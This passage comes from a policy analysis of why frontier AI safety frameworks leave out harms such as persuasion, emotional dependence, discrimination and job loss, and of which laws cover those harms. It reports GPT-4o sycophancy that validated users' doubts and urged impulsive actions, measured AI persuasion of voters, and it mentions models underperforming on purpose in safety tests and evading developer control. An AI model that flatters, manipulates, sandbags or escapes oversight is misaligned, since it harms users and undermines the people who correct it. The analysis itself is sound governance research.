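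The reverse problem matters just as much for Google's threshold. When someone changes their mind in one of these experiments, the researchers can't tell whether the model tricked that person or gave them a good argument. The researchers also could not ethically expose anyone to serious harm, so they measured effects where the stakes were small, and extending the results to severe harm remains a matter of judgement. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) acknowledges that such testing is "inherently difficult". Google released its materials so that others could run the same experiments.

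### How measurable persuasion is

Researchers outside the companies have run even larger experiments. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and had them talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

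The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 percentage points. Conversations with OpenAI's models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models. Most of GPT-4o's effect had worn off a month later, but 36% to 42% of it remained, so it could last long enough to matter in an election.

Hackenburg and colleagues even detected differences between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had trained the model further, and it dropped persuasion from its framework a few weeks after the newer version's date. Monitoring for misuse might miss a change like this, because it can happen without any user breaking a rule, but a routine test before release could detect it.

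Other results from the same experiments support OpenAI's view that persuasion needs solutions across society. The researchers gave a small, freely available model a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies, which made it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Many people could run a model like that themselves, and a release gate at OpenAI would not affect it.

A follow-up study makes it harder to know what a company should measure. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with one on a neutral topic. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the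 ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying information was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

The researchers compared only 15 combinations of model and prompt in one experiment and eight strategies in the other, so they could have missed a modest link between opinions and actions. Even so, a company that tested only opinions would be taking a risk. Both studies also relied on paid participants. Far fewer people may choose to spend several minutes debating politics with a chatbot without pay. Signing a petition also takes very little effort.

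Together, the experiments make it difficult to argue that persuasion can't be measured before release, but we can't use them to estimate the deaths or economic damage that a change in opinion would cause. If OpenAI's criteria do exclude persuasion, severity is a better reason for excluding it than measurability.

### Similar caveats, different decisions

OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back into its published policies in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, which it prefers to monitor after release. Google also calls its approach "exploratory" and gives almost the same warning that it may change. However, Google attached the warning to a threshold, while OpenAI set no risk tiers for manipulation.

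The companies are partly addressing different dangers. OpenAI's description centres on coordinated campaigns, while Google's threshold covers what a model can do to the person talking with it. Akbulut and colleagues did not test the use of models to write campaign material. Monitoring makes sense for campaigns because they take shape only after release. It works less well for manipulation in conversation, which researchers have now tested many times, including on OpenAI's own models.

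OpenAI and Google both look for plausible routes to severe harm but reached different decisions about persuasion, so the criteria leave a company considerable discretion. This doesn't prove that OpenAI acted in bad faith. Google also sells a chatbot, so commercial pressure alone can't explain why only OpenAI dropped persuasion, although Google's threshold is vague enough that adopting it may have restricted the company little. OpenAI's decision not to make persuasion a Research Category is the hardest to defend, because the category would have committed it only to developing threat models and tests. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid future restrictions, or it may have sincerely believed that its other teams were better placed to handle the problem.

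## Which other policies and laws cover the excluded harms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that other policies cover the harms their safety frameworks leave out, and existing policies and laws do cover all four harms to some extent. But most of the laws apply to employers, data-centre operators or companies that run chatbots, and do little to stop a developer from releasing a model. The rules that apply to developers before release mostly require a test or a document, and seldom specify what result would be bad enough to delay the release.

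### Company policies

OpenAI's usage policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit without human review. This rule could prevent a good deal of discrimination, but only if customers follow it or the company notices when they don't. Anthropic may consider its societal impacts research when deciding whether to release a model, but no published rule makes a release depend on that research.

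OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company made some goals in its Model Spec more explicit that October. For example, ChatGPT should respect users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming false beliefs that may stem from mental distress.

That April, OpenAI had learned that a written goal needs a test to check whether the model meets it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, when an update to GPT-4o led the model to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its release tests did not measure sycophancy and users in a small trial liked the new version. It began withdrawing the update within days.

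OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that most of the tests that could stop a release at the time were about users with malicious intent. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception and hallucination (making up facts) mainly to track progress, and its research on emotional reliance had no part in the release process. The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as "launch-blocking", even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial data looked good. It therefore accepted, at least in principle, that it might hold back a model for reasons outside its Preparedness Framework. This promise is the best evidence that a company's other policies can block a release over an excluded harm.

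### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests, along with mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. It wrote a detailed guide to the warning signs, such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot. It then tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations and used another AI model to check whether the responses broke its policies.

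The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 50.7% of the emotional-reliance conversations and 27.3% of the mental-health ones, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). An updated version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the August model would have done much better in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI could measure that model's performance on these cases only after releasing it, because the tests did not exist before then.

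Clinicians also compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o and found 42% fewer undesirable responses on emotional reliance. But OpenAI acknowledges that the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health subjects. With that much disagreement, it would be hard to defend a pass mark of 95% over one of 90%. It would be easier to justify a much lower minimum that the August model would still have missed.

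A few weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that both versions of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than their predecessors on the difficult emotional-reliance conversations. From early data on real use, OpenAI had high confidence that the Thinking version had improved. The Instant version seemed to have got worse, but the evidence was weak. OpenAI released both versions and said it was investigating.

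That decision was defensible, since the decline was small and the Instant version still did better than the August model. But OpenAI published no minimum score, so readers can't tell how much worse the results would have had to be for it to wait. In the same document, OpenAI treated GPT-5.1 as High risk in biology and chemistry and applied the required safeguards.

By September 2026 OpenAI was running separate emotional-reliance tests for users under 18, and its new model Astra did better on them than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs its baseline tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, to make sure the model's own behaviour meets "our safety bar". That passage doesn't give the score needed to meet the bar. OpenAI also introduced "blocking" alignment tests before wider use of Astra inside the company, because of the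 danger of cyberattacks. Its description of the emotional-reliance tests includes no such condition.

Outsiders have found the baseline tests hard to assess. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 document gave "vanishingly little detail" about them beyond the category names. OpenAI has since published an open benchmark, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday problems, such as stress or a difficult relationship, as well as emergencies. Such a benchmark makes models easier to compare, but it would act as a release gate only if a developer promised to withhold any model that scored below a certain level.

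Companies can make progress on harms outside their safety frameworks. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an independent test of 77 versions of AI models, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in mental health crises. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, though they still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The test covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, so it is only indirect evidence about emotional dependence.

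Developers report less about discrimination. Several of the 13 categories that OpenAI reported in October 2025 concern hate and harassment, but they measure whether the model will produce abusive material, not whether it treats people unequally. Anthropic's system cards do include tests for bias.

### What frontier AI laws count as a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for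 each violation.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk with much the same figures as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident also has to be of a particular kind:

- A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, a model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
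- A model evades the control of its developer or user.

None of the four excluded harms fits this definition. Lost wages are not property damage, and neither job losses nor carbon emissions come from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of more than 50 people in separate conversations, those deaths would probably not count either. The definition also doesn't list discrimination, however many people it affects.

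SB 53 requires a company to describe its own rules and then holds the company to them, but it does not set a level of risk above which the company may not release a model.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has more recently advanced similar legislation, according to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026).

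OpenAI supports all three states' efforts. Its public policy agenda, published in June (OpenAI, 2026), also calls for a national framework that would replace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". That wording would leave state laws on discrimination or companion chatbots in place, but the national law OpenAI has in mind would not obviously add to them. The company asks Congress for mandatory, capability-based safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Such rules suit weapons and cyberattacks better than harms that depend mostly on how people use a model.

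### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused and has to show compliance by other means. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

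Signatories must assess four named risks for every model the Code covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, the environment and economic security. A developer could consider each of the four excluded harms under one of these examples, although job loss fits under economic security less closely than the other three harms fit under theirs.

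If a developer finds that one of these is a systemic risk of its model, it must set an acceptable level for that risk and may not proceed with the model if the risk exceeds it. The Code could therefore turn an excluded harm into a tracked one without new legislation.

In practice, however, the developer mostly decides which other risks count as systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely. A developer can therefore leave out discrimination because weaker models also discriminate, or emotional attachment because people also become attached to simpler chatbots. This reasoning is close to OpenAI's "net new" criterion, and it may often be correct. But a company that wants a short list of risks can use it without having to convince anyone else before releasing the model. It cannot use the same reasoning to skip the four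 named risks.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

These laws have shaped the scope of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI uses the document in California as the framework that SB 53 requires, and in the European Union as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. It applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on the computing power used in training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such limit.

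Its list of dangers follows the law closely. Its four risk areas are the same as the Code's, and its description of loss of control repeats SB 53's list of crimes. But the upper two of its three capability tiers for biology use almost the same words as the definitions of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework.

Before a release, OpenAI tests whether a model may have reached a new tier, and it can follow up with expert testing or an outside evaluation. It treats a single round of testing as a lower limit on what the model can do, because better tools or prompts may bring out more. It then records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might change that conclusion.

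Under the document, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes any material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the European Union, and the subsidiary's board oversees the risks.

OpenAI does not say in the framework whether it considered the Code's other examples, such as non-discrimination or public mental health. It describes a "holistic" process that draws on its own research, outside experts and governments, and lists the four areas that its definition "currently" addresses. OpenAI may have considered the other subjects without mentioning them, since a public summary need not include everything.

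Scientific uncertainty alone would not explain why the excluded harms have no tiers. OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them "exploratory" and says they may change substantially. It could presumably have written provisional tiers for an excluded harm it already has tests for, such as emotional dependence.

SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, which gives the public a legal protection against tracked harms that it lacks against excluded ones. OpenAI promised in a blog post to block launches over bad behaviour, and it tests for emotional reliance outside its framework. SB 53 does not require it to keep the promise or run the tests, though consumer-protection law might punish it for misleading people about either. Anthropic's societal impacts research is in a similar position.

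### Laws for each excluded harm

Other laws were written with these harms in mind. The table lists the main instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Harm | Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it act before release? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | Air, water and land-use permits | Data-centre operators | Before a site is built or operates, regardless of the model | Yes |
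| Environmental costs | Energy documentation under the EU AI Act | Developers | Yes, but it sets no limit | Yes |
| Discrimination | US civil rights law | Employers, lenders, landlords | No | Yes |
| Discrimination | New York City's law on automated hiring tools | Employers and employment agencies | Before an employer uses the tool | Yes |
| Discrimination | High-risk duties under the EU AI Act | Companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as hiring | Before the product goes on sale | No; from December 2027 and August 2028 |
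| Emotional dependence | California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 | Companies that run the chatbots | Requires a crisis protocol before the chatbot may operate | Yes |
| Emotional dependence | OpenAI's baseline tests | OpenAI, by its own choice | Yes, with no published pass mark | Yes |
| Job loss | Laws on notice and consultation before layoffs | Employers | No | Yes |

**Environmental costs.** Permit law can stop a project outright. In the United States, a data centre that wants to run large gas turbines generally needs an air permit first, and local authorities can refuse permission to build. Officials who know the local air and water supply are better placed to make these decisions than an AI company's safety team, which is a good reason to leave local pollution out of a safety framework. But a permit concerns one site, and a developer can train or run a model that uses more energy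 at an approved site without seeking approval again.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to the Commission if it asks. They don't have to publish the figure, and the Act sets no limit on it. OpenAI supports sustainability reporting and promises to cover the costs of its energy use so that its operations don't raise electricity prices. These measures would help people who live near data centres, but they don't limit the total energy that AI uses.

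**Discrimination.** American employers, lenders and landlords are responsible for unlawful discrimination even if software made the recommendation. This protects applicants, although those who are rejected may never learn that an AI system was involved. New York City also requires employers to have an automated hiring tool independently audited for bias before they use it, and to publish a summary of the audit. Like OpenAI's baseline tests, the law doesn't set a score that a tool must reach.

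The European Union's rules would go further by requiring a company selling AI for hiring or credit decisions to examine its data for bias and show that the product met the legal requirements before putting it on the market. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

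Even then, the duties will fall mainly on the company that makes the hiring product. The developer of the underlying model will usually only have to supply documentation. If the bias comes from that model, hundreds of companies building on it may each have to discover the same problem. A single test by the developer would cost less and catch some of these problems earlier, but it could not replace the later checks, because bias also depends on how a company uses the model.

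Lawmakers can move faster on a narrower harm. From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of people, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Such apps would never meet the severity bar in SB 53. They are much easier to define than unfair treatment in hiring, where people disagree about what counts as fair.

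**Emotional dependence.** California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. To offer such a chatbot, a company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring people to crisis services. Every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

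The rule about protocols is the closest current law comes to a release gate for emotional dependence. But it only requires the company to have a protocol, and doesn't test how well the chatbot follows it. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article from the app company Veisund, counts two state laws that require such protocols and cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Much emotional dependence also never involves a crisis. An adult who gives up friends for a chatbot, and never mentions suicide, gets little from SB 243 beyond a notice that the chatbot is not human.

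OpenAI supports stronger rules to protect teenagers, including regular risk assessments before harm occurs, safeguards against manipulative interactions and independent audits. Its policy agenda has no comparable proposal for adults. Still, emotional dependence would be the easiest of the four harms to test for as a condition of release, because the company that develops the model often runs the chatbot as well, and OpenAI already does this testing.

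**Job loss.** In the United States, employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Employers in the European Union must consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies. These laws give people time to prepare, but they don't apply to the AI developer and don't stop employers from replacing staff with AI.

OpenAI's agenda for workers includes training, benefits that people keep when they change jobs, and public wealth funds. It would help people adapt to the effects of AI without requiring the company to forecast them. There is a good argument for leaving the larger decisions to governments, since few people would want an AI company to decide which occupations should survive, but this does not excuse the company from estimating the effects. None of these laws or policies requires anyone to estimate, before a model's release, how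 many people might lose work because of it.

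## Whether the selection criteria justify the exclusions

A developer can give principled reasons for keeping its list of dangers short. Extreme harms may deserve priority, release decisions require something measurable, some harms can't be corrected, and other institutions may handle everyday harms better. These arguments are stronger than many critics allow, but they don't apply equally to the four excluded harms. For example, a good reason for leaving out job loss may be a poor one for leaving out emotional dependence.

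### Priority for extreme harms

Companies have limited safety staff and can tolerate only so much delay, so it makes sense to focus on the outcomes that would be hardest to survive. The title of the essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) summarizes the general principle that the bigger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. A disaster that kills a million people at once may also be worse than a million separate deaths, because it can overwhelm the hospitals and governments that the survivors need.

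However, the essay replies to commentators who want to set existential risk aside in favour of present harms, and it suggests that people can care about both. The principle is a good reason to test for extreme harms first. It would justify leaving smaller harms ungated only if they added up to much less, and with a billion users they may not.

The comparison can be close, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose AI creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people, and a chatbot with a billion users seriously injures 1 in 100,000 of them each year, for instance by worsening a mental illness until the person needs hospital treatment. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year from the event (1,000,000 ÷ 1,000) and 10,000 serious injuries a year from the chatbot (1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000).

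The expected harms from the event and the chatbot are equal if ten such injuries are as bad as one death. Someone who thinks it would take fifty injuries to match a death should worry more about the event, and someone who thinks it would take five should worry more about the chatbot. The comparison also depends on the probability of the event, which nobody knows, whereas a company could at least try to count the injuries. If the yearly chance of the event is 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths fall to 100, and if it is 1 in 100, they rise to 10,000.

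The severity bars treat the two harms very differently:

| Severity bar | The event (invented) | The scattered injuries (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Above | Above, if the injuries count as grave |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: over 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Above | Below |
| California's SB 53: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Above, if it is of a listed kind | Below |
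| Anthropic's policy: "catastrophic", with no figure | Almost certainly above | Almost certainly below |
| Google's framework: "severe", with no figure | Almost certainly above | Unclear |

A single-incident rule excludes the injuries however many there are. Such a rule is defensible in a law because officials can establish that an explosion or a cyberattack happened and trace it to a model, but they could only estimate how many of the scattered injuries the chatbot caused. That difficulty is a much weaker reason for a company to ignore cumulative harm when it decides what to test.

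The better defence of a narrow list is that a gate on the listed harms would prevent more harm than a gate on the excluded ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that safeguards could halve the chance of the event but prevent only one injury in twenty. Each year they would save an expected 500 lives from the event and prevent 500 injuries, so the company would be right to work on the event first. To use this defence, a developer would have to estimate what a gate could achieve for the harms it actually excludes. None of the three leading frameworks contains such an estimate.

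### What a gate can measure

OpenAI sensibly requires that a tracked danger be measurable. A release gate works only if a test result can determine whether a model is released. Without such a test, a company would have to rely on impressions or block every release.

Some of the best academic support for this requirement comes from researchers who want a wider definition of safety. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) comes from the field of system safety, which developed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to reduce the risk of accidents. It argues against extending safety assessments to systemic harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, which affect whole communities or institutions. These harms are often indirect and slow, and politics, culture and the economy all influence them. The paper cites earlier work according to which nobody can identify such risks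 directly from a model's outputs, which makes them in some sense "non-testable".

The main objection to the measurability criterion is that companies can measure the harms they have paid to measure, such as those from biological weapons. OpenAI had no release test for emotional reliance in April 2025, but it had one by October. The lack of a test is therefore weak evidence that nobody could build one. OpenAI can also put a harm on its research list before anyone can measure it rigorously, so difficulty of measurement may explain why OpenAI doesn't track an excluded harm, but not why the harm is missing from the research list.

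More money doesn't solve every measurement problem, though. In the invented example, if the company followed 10,000 users for a year, it would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an injury. It would need to follow about 300,000 to raise that chance to 95%, and even then it might not know whether the chatbot caused the injury. It would have to test a stand-in instead, such as how the model responds to a simulated user who is withdrawing from friends.

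Tests for biological weapons risk are also stand-ins for the harm itself. Nobody has seen a chatbot help cause a pandemic, so testers can't check how well their scores predict one. For emotional dependence, researchers can at least compare test results with what later happens to real users. If imperfect stand-ins are good enough for weapons, rejecting them for emotional dependence is inconsistent. This argument is much weaker for job loss, because it is hard to think of any test of a model alone that would closely track unemployment.

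### Counting more than physical harm

System safety has traditionally covered physical harm to people, property and the environment. Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm, which they define broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress. Their definition sets a low threshold for what counts as harm, but they would call a system unsafe only if the risk of such harm were unacceptable, the same standard engineers apply to injuries.

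Fearnley and colleagues base their case partly on social media. Regulators who once dealt mainly with static websites came to see psychological harm as a safety problem, and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". The researchers also think that assessing psychological harm is feasible, because psychologists have improved their tools for it over the past two decades.

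They illustrate this with a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in safety engineering. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, in this case abusive or dangerous output from a chatbot. Its causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left, with preventive measures, such as more adversarial testing, between them and the event. The consequences, from minor to major psychological harm, go on the right, along with measures that could limit them, such as a cap on how much someone can use the chatbot. A developer could draw the same diagram for emotional dependence, with a user's withdrawal from other people as the unwanted event.

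By this standard, some of the excluded harms are safety problems and others are not. Pollution and ecological damage already fall within conventional system safety, and emotional dependence would fall within the wider version. Discrimination would stay outside as a systemic harm, and job loss probably would too. But systemic harms are hard to separate from safety problems. Fearnley and colleagues mention AI systems that led to wrongful arrests or denied care to vulnerable families, and suppose that the victims suffered psychologically. Unfair treatment could therefore count as a safety problem because of its effect on each person, even if discrimination across society does not.

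Their argument is about what a safety assessment should examine. It doesn't follow that a bad result should stop a release, because that decision also depends on whether anyone could repair the harm afterwards.

### Harms that people cannot undo

A developer can retrain a model that turns out to be biased, but retraining comes too late if the model has already helped someone release a pathogen. This is the best argument for using a release gate in particular, because a gate applies before the model is deployed, when the harm can still be prevented.

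The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Chinese technology companies and universities in several countries, recommends a division of this kind. It calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment where effects build up over time and there is longer to intervene, and it gives employment and education as areas where long-term effects are gradually accumulating. This division would be a principled reason for a narrow framework, provided that somebody monitored the gradual effects.

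But a harm that society can correct may be permanent for the person who suffers it. A developer can withdraw a chatbot but can't bring back someone who died by suicide after months of dependence on it. OpenAI doesn't specify in its criterion on irremediable harm whether a remedy has to work for each victim or only for society.

Correction also depends on someone noticing the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. A model that slightly favoured some job applicants over others might go on doing so for years, because each rejected applicant would see only one decision. Some harms also become harder to reverse the longer they last. Once employers have reorganised around a model and let experienced staff go, withdrawing the model would not restore the old jobs.

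### Slow harms as a route to catastrophe

Some researchers argue that slow harms could end in catastrophe. If they are right, a company's focus on the worst outcomes doesn't justify excluding these harms.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made an early version of the argument that the social and political effects of existing AI systems make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, developed it into a distinction between decisive catastrophes, which a very advanced AI system causes abruptly, and accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

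Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has worn away trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier problems would have ended civilisation alone, but together they left it unable to withstand the blackout.

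Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no such trigger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
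3. If AI replaces that work, people lose this second, less visible source of influence, and their votes and purchases also count for less.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to others, as when companies use wealth from AI to influence politics.
6. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

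A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Redistributing the profits might keep people fed, but it would make them even more dependent on that state. Kulveit and colleagues call people's eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and argue that it could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

Job loss looks very different on this account. If the argument is right, the outcome would be severe, new and impossible to remedy, and there is an identifiable path to it. That would meet four of OpenAI's five criteria. The fifth is measurability. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, including labour's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. These indicators describe a whole society, so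 a developer could not use them to tell whether its next model was safe to release. The researchers also say it is an open question at what point human influence becomes critically weak.

The accumulative argument brings job loss close to fitting OpenAI's Research Categories, so it supports adding job loss to that list much better than it supports a release gate. OpenAI also uses the list for abilities that cause no direct harm but could undermine its safeguards, such as a model's ability to underperform deliberately in safety tests. Widespread job loss or distrust could similarly undermine the safeguards that a society relies on.

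Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. The people in them put up no meaningful opposition as disaster approaches, whereas in past technological changes people organised and resisted, and sometimes changed the direction of events. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, arguing that competition would punish companies and countries that held back, and that growing economic power would help the winners shape public opinion. Their argument shows why resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail, so Jedlička's criticism should lower our confidence in the scenarios as forecasts. His criticism isn't very reassuring, though, because he expects that AI could bring major social conflict. Resistance would also come sooner if people had good information about what was happening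 to them.

Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to track. She argues that its complexity is a reason to monitor how effects combine and to look for early warning signs, though she accepts that this monitoring needs a lot of development. Her argument shows that monitoring would be valuable, but we don't yet know whether it would work.

The accumulative argument doesn't justify including every excluded harm in a safety framework either. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Discrimination appears in her scenario as one part of a wider loss of rights, and environmental damage is not among the scenario's five groups of risks. A cyberattack finally triggers the collapse. Most frameworks already cover cyberattacks, so a successful gate on them might have prevented the collapse in that form. For accumulative risks,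 she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work of addressing gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream of the model, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met.

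### Capability and use

Developers can argue that capabilities belong to the model, while discrimination and job loss depend on how customers use it. An employer can use the same model to rank job applicants or to write a newsletter. A developer testing the model before release would not know which employers would use it, for which jobs, or with what human checks.

The distinction is less sharp than it sounds. A terrorist who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, skill and the intention to kill. Developers handle this by assuming a certain kind of user in their threat models. They could just as well assume an ordinary employer and check whether the model treats similar applicants alike. Fearnley and colleagues argue more generally that safety is a property of a whole system in use, and that nobody can judge it from one component.

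A more important difference is that weapons misuse comes from a few people whose requests a developer can justifiably refuse, while job loss would come from many lawful business decisions. When an accountant asks a model for help with a spreadsheet, the developer can't tell whether the employer will use the time saved to take on more clients or to dismiss another accountant. Refusing all such requests would make the model much less useful.

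The argument from use is therefore strong for job loss. It is weaker for discrimination, since some of the bias may come from the model, and weaker still for emotional dependence, since the developer often also runs the chatbot. It applies only in part to environmental harm. The energy a model uses to answer a question depends partly on its design, but the resulting pollution depends on where the electricity comes from.

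### Whether other institutions are better placed

Regulators, courts and elected governments have powers and local knowledge that an AI company lacks. Fearnley and colleagues quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares a broad definition of AI safety to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for preventing discrimination and keeping laid-off workers employed.

Mowshowitz answered this kind of argument when OpenAI used it to drop persuasion. He agreed that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". Two institutions can share responsibility, as carmakers and traffic police do. The law covers the excluded harms only in part, and a regulator may need information that only the developer has, such as how many people talk to a chatbot for hours each day. It would also be harder to rely on governments to manage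 the effects of AI in the scenario *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, because they would be losing their reasons to serve citizens.

A developer could reply that it can share information without promising to withhold a model. This is a good reply and narrows the disagreement, provided that developers collect and publish the evidence governments need.

### Whether a longer list dilutes attention

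The last argument for a narrow scope is that adding a harm weakens the controls on the others. Senior staff have limited time before a release, so a company that promises to control twenty harms may control none of them properly.

Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics, that "safety" in AI has undergone "concept creep". Psychologists use this term for the way ideas about harm spread both to milder cases and to new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression among children, and now includes unintentional acts and adults' behaviour at work. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything becomes a safety issue, the word "safety" could become "operationally meaningless". They also mention the danger of "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement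 in its models as progress on safety.

The paper gives only limited support to the narrow frameworks. It takes no position on whether expanding the meaning of safety is good or bad overall, and it identifies benefits, such as a fuller picture of how risks interact and more pressure on developers to explain which harms they address. It also counts existential risk among the additions, because safety engineers traditionally dealt with more familiar damage to health, property and the environment. A company that tracks loss of control has already gone beyond the traditional meaning of safety, so it can't consistently use that meaning to exclude psychological harm. A framework with a specific test for each harm would also be less likely to become vague than a general statement about safety.

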